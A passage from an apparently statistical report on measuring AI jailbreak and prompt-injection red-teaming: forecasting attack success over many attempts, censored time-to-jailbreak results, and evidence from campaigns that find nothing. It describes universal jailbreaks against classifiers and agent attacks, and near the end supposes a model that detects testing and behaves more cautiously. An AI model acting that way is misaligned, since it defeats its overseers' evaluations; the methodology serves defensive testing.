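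The same calculation can estimate what would happen if each of the ten attackers from the start of the report had fifty sessions instead of six. Here each attacker, rather than each goal, has its own success probability. With the best-fitting settings (0.09 and 0.43), about 42% of attackers would get in at least once in fifty sessions, up from 30% in six. With a smaller spread of skill that is also consistent with the data (ρ = 0.25), about 65% would. The simple formula would give almost 100%.

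### Fitting the formula and testing it

Feng and colleagues' procedure has three steps.

1. Make the same number of attempts, *n*, at every goal, and count the successes for each.
2. Find the α and β that make those counts most probable. This is the beta-binomial fit from the previous section.
3. Start from the measured ASR@*n* and use α to extend it to a larger number of attempts, *N*.

The third step uses what they call the anchored formula:

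ASR@*N* = 1 − (1 − ASR@*n*) × (*n*/*N*)^α

A team that has run *n* attempts at each goal can estimate the risk from *n* or fewer attempts without extrapolating. If an attacker succeeds in 2 of 100 attempts at a goal, the chance that ten attempts picked at random from those 100 include a success is 1 − (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), or 19%. Averaging this chance over all goals gives ASR@10.

The researchers tested their method on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. They used three attacks: random changes to letters and capitals, a model trained to add strings that provoke an answer, and a reasoning model that rewrites the request. The targets were two small, old models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini. Two automated judges scored the replies, making twelve combinations of attack, target and judge.

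The anchored formula used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's own observed rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, had an average error of 12.04 points. The simpler method predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed, so its predictions tend to be too low.

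The average error is small partly because some cases were easy to predict. In six of the twelve combinations, the attack eventually succeeded on more than 97% of requests, which left little room for error. The largest error was about six percentage points, for the letter-changing attack on GPT-4.1 mini. The formula predicted that the attack would still have failed on 17.5% of requests after 1,000 attempts, but the actual figure was 11.4%, so a developer relying on the forecast would have overestimated the model's remaining defences by about half.

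Using less data made the forecasts worse, but not drastically. The average error was 2.3 points with 50 attempts per request, and 2.9 points with 40 requests instead of 159. Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 50 is a twentyfold extrapolation, the largest among these results. Feng and colleagues also fitted a straight line, as Hughes and colleagues had done, and found it less accurate than the anchored formula at five times the measured number of attempts.

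The simplest confidence interval for the forecast allows only for uncertainty in α and treats the measured ASR@*n* as exact. This makes it too narrow for a claim about new goals, where each goal counts as one trial. In the Opus 4.5 system card, for example, attackers had 200 attempts to take control of the computer use of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They succeeded in 92.9% of scenarios with safeguards and 85.7% without them. Those percentages correspond to 13 and 12 of 14 scenarios, a difference of one. The 95% Wilson interval for 12 of 14 is 60% to 96%.

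The judge's false positives also add up over repeated attempts, so a forecast for 1,000 attempts may reflect the judge's errors more than the system's behavior.

### Attacks can change places

An attack that does better than another on the first attempt can do worse over many attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, the trained model that adds strings beat random letter changes on the first attempt, but the letter changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the letter changes had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and the trained model on 75.2%. An attack that works very well on some goals and hardly ever on the rest gets most of its successes early, while an attack with a small chance on nearly every goal keeps succeeding on new ones.

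Models can differ in the same way. In the September coding test, attackers succeeded in 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1 and 2.68% on Opus 5 with thinking switched on, more than a threefold difference. After 200 attempts per scenario, they had broken 31 of 40 scenarios on Fable 5.1 and 27 on Opus 5. The gap between the two models is therefore much smaller against a persistent attacker than against occasional attacks.

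α and β depend on the goals and attacks as well as the model, so a forecast from one test doesn't carry over to a new one. In July, Anthropic reported that Gray Swan's contest attacks succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. In September, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and several hundred attacks, the rate was 4.8%. The September test also sent some requests to an older model, as Anthropic's products do, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

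### A forecast from three published figures

The Opus 4.5 figures are enough for a rough version of the anchored formula. After ten attempts, 66.4% of goals were unbroken, and after a hundred, 37.0%. The tenfold increase in attempts left 0.370/0.664, or 55.7%, of the remaining goals unbroken. Since 10^(−α) = 0.557, α is about 0.25. Another tenfold increase would leave 55.7% of the 37.0%, or 20.6%, so the forecast is that about 79% of goals would be broken after 1,000 attempts.

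This uses only three overall rates, while the full procedure needs the number of successes for each goal. Several different assumptions about the goals fit those rates, and the table shows how much the forecast depends on which one is right.

| Assumption | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported rates | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | not measured |
| Anchored formula, α = 0.25 | not used | 33.6% | 63.0% | 79% |
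| Beta distribution that matches 1 and 100 attempts | 4.7% | 27.5% | 63.0% | 84% |
| 63% of goals fall 7.5% of the time, the rest never | 4.7% | 34% | 63.0% | 63% |

The last row fits the reported rates better than the beta distribution does, and it implies that 900 more attempts would achieve no further goals. Under the beta distribution, every goal has at least a tiny chance of being achieved on each attempt, so the predicted success rate always approaches 100% as attempts increase. The anchored forecast of 79% is too high if some goals are impossible, but somewhat too low if the beta distribution is right, because the curve was still steepening between 10 and 100 attempts.

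The number of successes for each goal would largely show which row of the table is correct. If the last row were correct, only about 1% of goals would have exactly one or two successes in 100 attempts. Under the beta distribution in the table, about 21% would. Developers who publish ASR@*k* should therefore publish these counts too. Without them, a reasonable forecast for 1,000 attempts could be anywhere from 63% to 84%.

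The uncertainty is greater when estimating how many attempts it would take to reach a given share of goals. Reaching 90% of goals would take about 17,000 attempts with the anchored formula and fewer than 4,000 with the beta distribution, and no number would be enough if 37% of goals are impossible. Feng and colleagues tested this kind of forecast only close to their data. They used 200 attempts per request to estimate how many it would take to break 95% of requests. In the three cases they list, the true numbers were 223, 320 and 484, and their estimates were within about 20%.

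### When attackers learn

All these formulas assume that an attacker's chance of reaching a given goal is the same on every attempt, but that chance can change when a person studies each refusal and adjusts tactics. Suppose an attacker fails 50 times with a 0.1% chance each time, then finds a trick that works 20% of the time. The chance of at least one success in the next ten attempts is 89%, while a forecast using the earlier 0.1% chance would be about 1%. The reusable templates in the prompt injection competition were discoveries of this kind.

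An attacker may also find that a trick for one goal works on twenty others. The attacker then achieves them all at about the same time, and the curve jumps instead of rising smoothly. The timing of the jump can't be predicted from earlier data. A curve fitted to independent attempts may therefore underestimate the risk from a skilled attacker, even though the simple formula overestimated it for a program that repeats itself.

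An attacker that a report calls "adaptive" may not have learned during the test. The coding results above come from Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks through search and training. For the 2026 models, Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged. Its 200 attempts are therefore closer to repeated draws from one fixed attacker, and the beta formula may suit them reasonably well. They don't show what Shade could do if it trained against the new model itself. However, few real attackers can train on the exact test scenarios beforehand, as Shade did.

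The number of attempts is a poor measure of effort for an attacker who learns, and hours of work are usually better. A team can still report ASR@*k* for such an attacker, but it should measure the curve up to the *k* it cares about instead of extrapolating from fewer attempts.

### Forecasting rare failures from the worst cases

A developer may also want to know what will happen when millions of ordinary users each send different requests. This differs from one attacker repeatedly pursuing the same goal, because the danger comes from a few unusual requests that are much more likely than the rest to draw a harmful reply.

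*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimates each test request's probability of producing the harmful behaviour, which can be far too small to show up in ordinary testing. For a specified harmful reply, this probability can be calculated by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each word. The paper then takes only the requests with the highest probabilities and applies extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict rare floods from past high-water marks. On suitable logarithmic scales, the highest probabilities fall close to a straight line, which can be extended to more requests than anyone has tested.

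Suppose that, among 1,000 test requests, the tenth-worst has a probability of 10^(−6) and the worst has 10^(−4). The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, between the worst 1 in 100 requests and the worst 1 in 1,000. Extending the line reduces it by another third for each tenfold increase in the number of requests, to 2.67 for 10,000 requests, 1.78 for 100,000 and 1.19 for a million. The worst of a million requests would then have a probability of about 6.5%, although none of the thousand tested had more than 0.01%.

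Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. The beta formula was checked over only a ten- or twentyfold increase, but the two checks aren't directly comparable, since the beta formula's check adds attempts at the same goals and theirs adds new requests. The extreme-value method also assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones. An attacker searching for the worst request can find it much sooner than random users would, and a new jailbreak may fall outside the tested range.

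### Choosing *k*

The right *k* is the number of attempts a real attacker could make before running out of money or access. Anthropic points out that its 200-attempt tests favor the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. If the attacker has a copy of the model on their own computer, nobody can detect the attempts or ban the account, so only the cost of computing limits *k*.

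Sometimes an attacker makes one attempt against each of many victims, for example by sending the same malicious email to a thousand people who use AI agents. Each recipient's risk is then close to the single-attempt rate, but the attacker's chance of fooling at least one agent depends on all thousand attempts. Those attempts aren't independent, because an email that fails against one agent will probably fail against similar ones.

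The choice of measure can change how effective a safeguard looks. On Fable 5.1, Anthropic's probes, which check incoming material for hidden instructions, cut the share of coding attacks that succeeded from 9.26% to 2.05%, a 78% reduction. With 200 attempts per scenario, they cut the number of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded from 31 to 18, a reduction of only 42%. If an attacker could realistically make only a few attempts before someone noticed, the first figure is more useful.

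*k* should be the smallest number of attempts that any of the attacker's constraints allows. For example, an attacker with $1,000 could make 10,000 attempts if each costs 10 cents. But if each failed attempt has a 2% chance of getting the account banned, an account lasts about 50 attempts on average. An attacker who can open 20 accounts therefore gets about 1,000 attempts, so *k* should be 1,000. If the team can run only 100 attempts per goal, the anchored formula can extrapolate from 100 to 1,000 for an attacker who doesn't learn. If the attacker could open 2,000 accounts, money would become the limit and *k* would rise to 10,000, well beyond the range in which Feng and colleagues tested the formula.

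## Interpreting time to first success and campaigns that find nothing

When attackers learn as they go, a team can record how many hours they needed instead of how many attempts they made. For each campaign, the team records the time of the first success or, if there was none, the time the attackers stopped. A campaign that finds nothing still provides evidence, but how much depends on how long the attackers tried and whether they would have found a weakness if one existed.

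### Censored results

A result is censored if the campaign ended before any success. We then know only that a success would have taken longer than the time spent. Seven of the ten attackers in the invented exercise have censored results. Suppose each session lasted an hour, and attacker A first succeeded in the first hour, B in the third and C in the fifth.

Three of the ten attackers got in, after 1, 3 and 5 hours, and the other seven stopped without success after six hours each. Dividing the number of first successes by all the hours that people spent before succeeding or stopping gives 3 successes in 1 + 3 + 5 + 42 = 51 hours, or one per 17 hours. Two common shortcuts make this system look weaker than it is. Averaging only the three successful attackers gives a time to success of 3 hours, and treating the other seven as if they had succeeded when they stopped gives 5.1 hours.

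This estimate assumes that every attacker has the same constant chance of success per hour, which describes these ten people poorly. It implies that 95% of attackers would get in within fifty hours, while the models in the previous section, which allow for differences in skill, give 42% to 65%. A team that doesn't want to rely on either assumption can report that the median time to success is more than six hours. How much more is unknown, because fewer than half of the attackers got in.

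If attackers stop at different times, the Kaplan-Meier method estimates the share who would have succeeded by each hour. Each time someone succeeds, it multiplies the share still locked out by the fraction of those still attacking who did not succeed. Suppose one of the seven had gone home after two hours. The share still locked out after six hours would be 9/10 × 7/8 × 6/7, or 67.5%, so about 32% would have got in.

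The method assumes that people who leave early would have been as likely to succeed as those who stayed. Someone who gives up because nothing is working was probably less likely to succeed, in which case the estimate makes the system look weaker than it is. The team should therefore record why each person stopped.

### Rates per hour

If successes arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, regardless of what has happened before, the number in *T* hours follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ*T*, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ*T*). This distribution gives exact 95% limits on the mean in the same way that the binomial gives the Clopper-Pearson interval. For example, the upper limit after zero successes is 3.7 because e^(−3.7) is about 2.5%.

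| Successes observed | Lower limit on expected number | Upper limit on expected number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 10.2 |

Dividing by the hours spent gives the limits on the rate. For the 3 successes in 51 hours, the rate is between about 1.2 and 17 per 100 hours, so the average time to success could be from 6 to 82 hours. With no successes, the numerator for a one-sided 95% limit is 3.0 instead of 3.7. This is the rule of three applied to hours.

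A single success provides very little information about a rate, since the rate's upper limit is 220 times its lower limit. If the campaign was planned to end at the first success, the upper limit falls from 5.6 to 3.7, but it is still almost 150 times the lower limit.

Hours that are added together also have to be of the same kind. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks. Nobody knows how many hours of expert work that equals, so adding GPU hours to expert hours would be meaningless. When a developer fixes a jailbreak, the hours attackers spent before the fix no longer count as time spent on the current system.

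### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier system using a publicly known weakness, and more than 7 hours to jailbreak the later one, which required a new attack. The report describes this as a roughly 40-fold difference in expert effort.

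Each time comes from a single discovery. If both systems were equally hard to break, with the same constant chance of discovery per hour, the later one would have a 1 in 41 (2.4%) chance of taking at least 40 times as long by luck. This is because multiplying the earlier time by 40 is equivalent to running that search at one fortieth of the speed, and the slowed search would still finish first with probability (1/40) / (1/40 + 1).

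The chance of a ratio of *R* or more is 1/(1 + *R*), which equals 2.5% when *R* is 39. The 95% interval therefore runs from the observed ratio divided by 39 to the observed ratio multiplied by 39. For a ratio of about 40, the interval is about 1 to about 1,600. The two timings barely rule out equal difficulty and give almost no information about the size of the difference.

This interval is probably too wide because it assumes a constant chance of success per hour. Developing a new jailbreak tends to take several steps, and the total time for several steps varies less than the time for one lucky discovery. If each attack had taken four equally hard steps in sequence, the interval would be about 9 to 180. But the 10 minutes doesn't seem to fit that model. The expert was applying an attack that somebody else had already developed, so the time mostly reflects what was public that day. AISI has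 also tested more than 30 systems, and if it chose this pair because the contrast was striking, the true ratio is probably smaller than 40.

Other results in the report support the trend. Some recent systems can still be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone can find, while others take specialists many hours. The long times occur mostly where companies have added extra layers of defence, especially against biological misuse. General capability, as measured by scores on a science test, explains only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack.

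In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) reports that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He also compares recent models from two companies, one of which took about 5 hours and the other about 30 minutes. Taken alone, neither comparison rules out equal difficulty, because the intervals for both ratios start below 1, at 0.8 for the 30-fold difference and 0.3 for the tenfold difference.

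Still, the comparison within one model is useful because it rules out some alternative explanations, such as the testers having changed their methods over six months. The long times also occur where we would expect them, given the companies' investment. The extra defences therefore probably slow attackers down, although "40 times" isn't a reliable measure of how much. Davies calls time to attack "a pretty rough metric" and says AISI is working on better ones.

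AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so none of its times for these systems is censored. More recently, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, and AISI could not verify the final version. The six hours therefore apply only to the earlier safeguards, and we don't have a measured time for the final ones.

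### Systems that "held" on FAR.AI's leaderboard

We can measure effort in money instead of hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's July summary of the jailbreak test described earlier, reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. It reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held", and estimates that finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000.

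The testers first tried each of the 1,000 random jailbreaks and the single expert's 500 on 40 goals, for a total of 60,000 attempts per model. They then ran longer tests only on the jailbreaks that did well. Across all models, they sent several hundred thousand prompts.

The headline costs are averages for the random search, which found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok at $58 each and 18 on Gemini at $278 each. These figures imply a budget of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

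These costs depend heavily on how one calculates them. FAR.AI's summary gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok's cyber safeguards. Timm and colleagues also model an attacker who wants one reliable jailbreak, has to pay to confirm that it works and gains little from near-copies of the same idea. Breaking the same safeguards costs that attacker $206, or $954 without a cheap first screen to discard bad candidates. The ranking of the models stays the same throughout.

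"Held" is a censored result. The search ended without a success, so we know only that finding one would cost more than some amount, and Timm and colleagues note that the cost could be unlimited. They give the same lower limit, $14,200, for all twelve combinations of model and subject where the random search found nothing, so we can't use it to tell whether Claude or GPT is harder to break. One of the twelve is Grok on biology, although the whole random search on Grok seems to have cost about $3,700. The $14,200 must therefore depend on the cost model's assumptions as well as on what the team spent.

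The result may be easier to interpret as a limit on the share of jailbreak combinations that work. None of the 1,000 random combinations succeeded, which puts the 95% upper bound on that share at 0.3%. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so 300,000 working combinations could exist without contradicting the result.

The judge also missed nearly a quarter of real successes in the team's check, so a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of the goals in a subject to reach the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. The check included older Claude and GPT models, but the sample contained no real successes against them, so it can't be used to estimate how many successes the judge would miss on models of that kind.

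The test used only fixed scripts because running adaptive attacks on so many goals would have cost too much. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) suggests that leaving out adaptive attacks matters. It tested four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 blocked nearly all attempts to disguise a request with fixed tricks, and most of the attacks that still worked were adaptive. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues showed that stronger adaptive attackers could break defences first reported as near-perfect.

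### The Constitutional Classifiers tests

Anthropic's tests of *Constitutional Classifiers* show what can happen after a long search finds nothing. The classifiers are separate models that read a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block harmful content. Anthropic ran two large public tests of them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now a very old model.

| | Bounty programme | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
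| Estimated effort | over 3,000 hours | about 3,700 hours |
| Duration | two months | seven days |
| Questions to unlock | ten, on several kinds of weapon | eight, on chemical weapons |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000, announced two days in |
| Universal jailbreaks | none | one, plus one borderline |

In the bounty programme, a universal jailbreak had to get answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 submitted reports met this standard, although nine succeeded on more than six questions. More than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question, but only four on the hardest. A count of zero universal jailbreaks leaves out these partial successes.

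Zero universal jailbreaks in 3,000 hours gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 1 per 1,000 hours. Anthropic estimated the hours from usage logs and participants' own reports, with an average estimate of 4,720 and a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Using "over 3,000" is therefore cautious. With 4,720 hours, the limit would be 0.6 per 1,000.

Anthropic excluded one report that at first seemed to be a universal jailbreak. A programming error had let a short stretch of text reach the user after the classifier flagged it. Excluding the report makes sense for a claim about the classifiers, but a claim about the whole system should include it. One success in 3,000 hours would raise the upper limit to 1.9 successes per 1,000 hours, using the table's two-sided limits.

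The demo opened on 3 February 2025, and one team found a universal jailbreak before it closed. One success in 3,700 hours is a rate of 0.27 per 1,000 hours, with a 95% interval from 0.007 to 1.5. That rate is compatible with the bounty programme's limit of 1 per 1,000 hours. If the true rate had been 0.27 per 1,000 hours in both tests, the bounty programme would have had a 44% chance of finding nothing.

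Another check is to assume that the rate was the same in both. A single success would then have fallen in the demo 55% of the time, because the demo had 55% of the combined hours. If the borderline jailbreak also counts, both successes would have fallen in the demo about 30% of the time. The results therefore give hardly any reason to think the demo system was easier to break.

They also don't show that it was equally hard to break in both tests, because too much changed between them. The prototype in the bounty programme refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical, and Anthropic had since developed a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The demo had fewer questions, all on one subject, and its automated grader told participants whether each answer was good enough. Most people in the bounty programme got feedback once and then had one retry.

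The two tests also counted participants differently. To count as active in the bounty programme, someone had to send at least 15 queries and be blocked at least three times. The demo's 339 people had all passed its first question, so that number excludes anyone who tried but never passed it. If the 3,700 hours also exclude the time those people spent, the true rate was lower than 0.27 per 1,000 hours.

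The timing of the successes in the demo is a stronger reason to doubt a constant rate. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. (Anthropic judged that two of the four had not used anything close to a universal jailbreak.) With even effort and a constant rate, the chance of all four successes coming in the last two days would be (2/7)^4, or 0.7%. Effort probably wasn't even, because Anthropic announced the prizes on the third day. But even if half the hours came in the last two days, the chance would be only 6%.

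Learning could also explain the pattern. Participants had to pass the questions in order and could build on what had worked earlier. The classifiers stayed the same throughout the demo, so nothing participants learned went out of date.

Suppose Anthropic had closed the demo after five days. If effort was spread evenly, participants would have spent about 2,640 hours without anyone passing all eight questions, which gives an upper limit of 1.1 passes per 1,000 hours. Over the next two days, participants passed all eight at a rate of about 3.8 per 1,000 hours, more than three times that limit. The limit would have been correct for attackers who never improved, but it was too low for these participants because they got better during the demo.

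A large pooled total of hours can also come from many people who each worked only briefly. The bounty programme's 3,000 hours average about 16 per active participant, and the demo's average about 11. If a universal jailbreak typically takes one person 100 hours of steady work, we can't infer much from either total about how someone willing to work that long would do.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a successor that cost attackers more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. The upper limit is 1.8 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours, which is higher than the limit for the original prototype because the attackers spent fewer hours. The successor may well be stronger, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere. For instance, having one classifier read both sides of a conversation cut successful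 attacks by more than half. (The article also says that the earlier universal jailbreak came from a bug bounty programme, whereas Anthropic's original account in *Constitutional Classifiers* places it in the public demo.)

### How much a failure to find anything should change our minds

An upper limit shows which rates are still plausible. A developer deciding on a release may instead want to know how much a clean result should lower the odds that the system is unsafe. Kaur answers this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is for an unsafe system and for an acceptable one. Let *q*₁ be the chance that one trial succeeds against an unsafe system, and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If *n* independent trials all fail, the likelihood ratio is

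((1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀))^*n*

The developer multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio. Suppose an unsafe system gives harmful replies to 1 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable system does so for 1 in 2,000. After 520 harmless replies, the ratio is 0.77, which lowers the probability that the system is unsafe only from 50% to 44%. If harmful replies were ten times as common in both systems, the same 520 harmless replies would give a ratio of 0.073 and reduce the odds by a factor of 14.

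A single harmful reply can be evidence for or against a system being unsafe, depending on the rates of harm being compared. If the unsafe system gives harmful replies at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable one at 1 in 2,000, one harmful reply among 520 makes the unsafe system more likely. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the unsafe system would be expected to give about five harmful replies and the acceptable one between two and three, so seeing only one reduces the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nearly seven. With 520 prompts and an acceptable rate half the unsafe one, a single harmful reply becomes evidence against the system being unsafe once the unsafe rate exceeds about 0.27%.

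Fixed prompts can't provide enough evidence about very rare harms at any affordable scale. If a team can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't even halve the odds that the system is unsafe when an unsafe system would produce the harm on fewer than about 1 in 72,000 prompts. Kaur argues that developers should then look for other kinds of evidence instead of enlarging the test.

A single failure by a skilled campaign can provide more evidence, but only if the campaign would succeed much more often against an unsafe system than against an acceptable one. Kaur calls this discrimination. In the earlier example, where a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, one failure cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead breaks 85% of acceptable systems, five failures cut those odds by a factor of only 7.6. The attack success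 rate against unsafe systems is 90% in both cases, so a developer can't use it to determine which campaign would be more informative.

### Positive controls

To calculate the likelihood ratio, the team needs to estimate *q*₁. It can do this with a positive control, a system known to be vulnerable that the red team attacks in the same way as the real target. If the team can't break the control, its failure to break the target means little. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their testers break them.

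The FAR.AI test had something close to a positive control in Grok and Gemini. The same random search that found nothing on Claude Fable 5 found 18 universal jailbreaks on Gemini. If 1.8% of combinations had worked on Claude too, the chance of finding none in 1,000 would be less than one in ten million, so we can be confident that Claude wasn't as weak as Gemini against these attacks. But if 1 combination in 10,000 had worked, the search would still have found nothing 90% of the time, so its success on Gemini doesn't show that it can reliably find rarer weaknesses.

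We can treat the Constitutional Classifiers demo as a rough control for the bounty programme. At the demo's rate, 3,000 hours of attacks on an equally breakable system would find nothing 44% of the time, while attacks on an unbreakable system would always find nothing. The likelihood ratio is 0.44, so someone who began with even odds should lower the probability that the prototype is as breakable as the demo system from 50% to 31%. That is a modest change for 3,000 hours of work, and it relies on a rate estimated from a single success.

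*q*₀ is harder to measure, because the team needs a system it already knows is acceptable. If the team knows only an upper bound on *q*₀, using that bound makes the evidence look weaker than it is, which is the safer error. Kaur's reporting template includes both rates.

### A worked example

The costs of error determine how much evidence is enough. Kaur divides the cost of releasing an unsafe system by the cost of delaying an acceptable one, and calls the result *L*. Releasing is worthwhile once the odds that the system is unsafe fall to 1/*L* or lower. The likelihood ratio therefore has to be at most

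1 / (*L* × starting odds)

If *L* is 100 and the starting odds are even, the ratio must be 0.01 or less. Distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% would then take 915 harmless replies, and distinguishing 0.01% from 0.005% would take about 92,000.

Here is how a developer could apply this to expert campaigns, with invented numbers.

1. The developer thinks the system is as likely to be unsafe as acceptable, and that releasing an unsafe system would be 20 times as costly as an unnecessary delay. The ratio must be 0.05 or less.
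2. The red team runs ten separate campaigns against a positive control and breaks it in eight, so *q*₁ is about 80%.
3. From tests on a system it considers acceptable, the team puts *q*₀ at 10%.
4. One campaign against the new system finds nothing. The ratio is 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, which isn't enough.
5. Another campaign finds nothing. The ratio is now 0.22 × 0.22, or 0.049, which just meets the threshold. The probability that the system is unsafe has fallen from 50% to 4.7%.

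The conclusion is sensitive to the positive control's result of 8 out of 10, which has a 95% Wilson interval of 49% to 94%. If *q*₁ were 49%, the ratio after two clean campaigns would be 0.32, and the developer would need six clean campaigns to meet the threshold. Running more campaigns against the control may therefore be a better use of money than running more against the target.

### When campaigns share a blind spot

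Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the campaigns are independent. Even if a new operator starts each campaign from scratch, two operators from the same team may know the same techniques. If none of those techniques exposes the weakness, both operators will miss it.

Suppose 15% of unsafe systems have a kind of weakness that this team never finds. In the other 85%, each campaign succeeds 94% of the time, so the overall success rate is still 80% and the positive control results would look the same. Two campaigns would both find nothing in an unsafe system about 15.3% of the time, compared with 4% if the campaigns were independent. They would both find nothing in an acceptable system 81% of the time. The ratio is 0.153/0.81, or 0.19, almost four times the value calculated before, and the probability that the system is unsafe rises from 4.7% to 16%.

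No number of campaigns by the same team would bring the ratio down to 0.05, because an unsafe system has at least a 15% chance of surviving them all. Two teams with unrelated blind spots would meet the threshold with one campaign each, provided each team breaks the control about 80% of the time.

A team can check whether its campaigns share blind spots by attacking several controls with different weaknesses. If the campaigns break some controls nearly every time and others never, their failures are not independent. Ten campaigns against a single control can't reveal this, because the weakness is the same in every campaign.

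Fixed prompts have the same problem when many come from one template. In one of Kaur's examples, with 25 prompts per template and an intra-class correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. Using 153 in the formula is only approximate, but with harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result would cut the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 2 instead of 14.

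Every campaign may also find nothing for the same reason, even when the teams have nothing in common, if the target detects that it is being tested and behaves more cautiously. A positive control that doesn't detect tests would be easier to break than the target, so *q*₁ would be too high and the clean result would look more reassuring than it should.

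## Comparing two systems or testing a fix

After a red team finds a weakness, the developer usually changes the system and wants to know whether the change helped. Suppose the developer changes the system after the ten-attacker exercise, and the same ten people each run six more sessions against the new version.

| Attacker | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| B | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
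| C | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| D to J | 0 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| **Total** | **9 of 60 (15%)** | **3 of 60 (5%)** |

The success rate fell by two thirds and nobody did better than before, but the comparison rests on only 12 successes.

### Testing the difference

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two systems were equally secure. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Fisher's exact test calculates the p-value directly from the counts. If the fix had no effect, the 12 successes were equally likely to fall in any of the 120 sessions. They would then split 9 to 3 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 13% of the time, so the p-value is 0.13.

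Fisher's test treats the sessions as independent, but the same ten people ran them all. A sign test avoids this problem by counting attackers instead of sessions. It leaves out anyone whose result didn't change and treats each of the others as a coin flip. Three attackers did worse after the fix and none did better. Three coin flips all land the same way a quarter of the time, so the p-value is 0.25.

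The other seven attackers never beat the old version, so they can't do worse against the new one and can't show an improvement. Even if the fix had stopped every attack, the sign test would have given a p-value of 0.25. Five attackers who all did worse would give 0.06 and six would give 0.03, so the team needs at least six people who can beat the old version before this test can reach significance.

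The team should report the size of the drop with an interval as well as the p-value, because a p-value above 0.05 doesn't mean that the fix failed. Newcombe's method, which combines the Wilson intervals for the two rates, gives a drop of 10 percentage points with a 95% interval from −1 to 22. As a ratio, the interval runs from a 91% cut to a 17% rise. The team can also average the ten individual drops, which gives the same 10 points with an interval from −5 to 25. This second interval is better for a claim about new attackers, but it is rough because attacker A accounts for four of the six lost successes. On this evidence, a developer could reasonably keep a fix with few drawbacks, but shouldn't announce that it cut successful attacks by two thirds.

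### How many sessions a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. To have 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, the number of independent sessions per system is about

*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and 0.84 sets the power. For 15% and 5%, the formula gives 137. A slightly more exact version, used in the table, gives about 140.

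| True success rates | Sessions per system |
|---|---|
| 30% and 10% | 62 |
| 15% and 5% | 140 |
| 15% and 7.5% | 280 |
| 15% and 10% | 690 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 |

Fisher's test is more conservative and needs about 160 sessions to distinguish attack success rates of 15% and 5%. Kaur notes that the most common improvement claimed in safety reports is a 50% reduction, which takes thousands of sessions to confirm if attacks on the old system succeed only 1% of the time.

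With 60 sessions per system, the exercise had less than a 50% chance of detecting a true drop from 15% to 5%. Small tests also overstate the differences they detect. At this sample size, a measured drop must be at least 10 points to be significant under Fisher's test, so the significant results will overstate a true 10-point drop on average.

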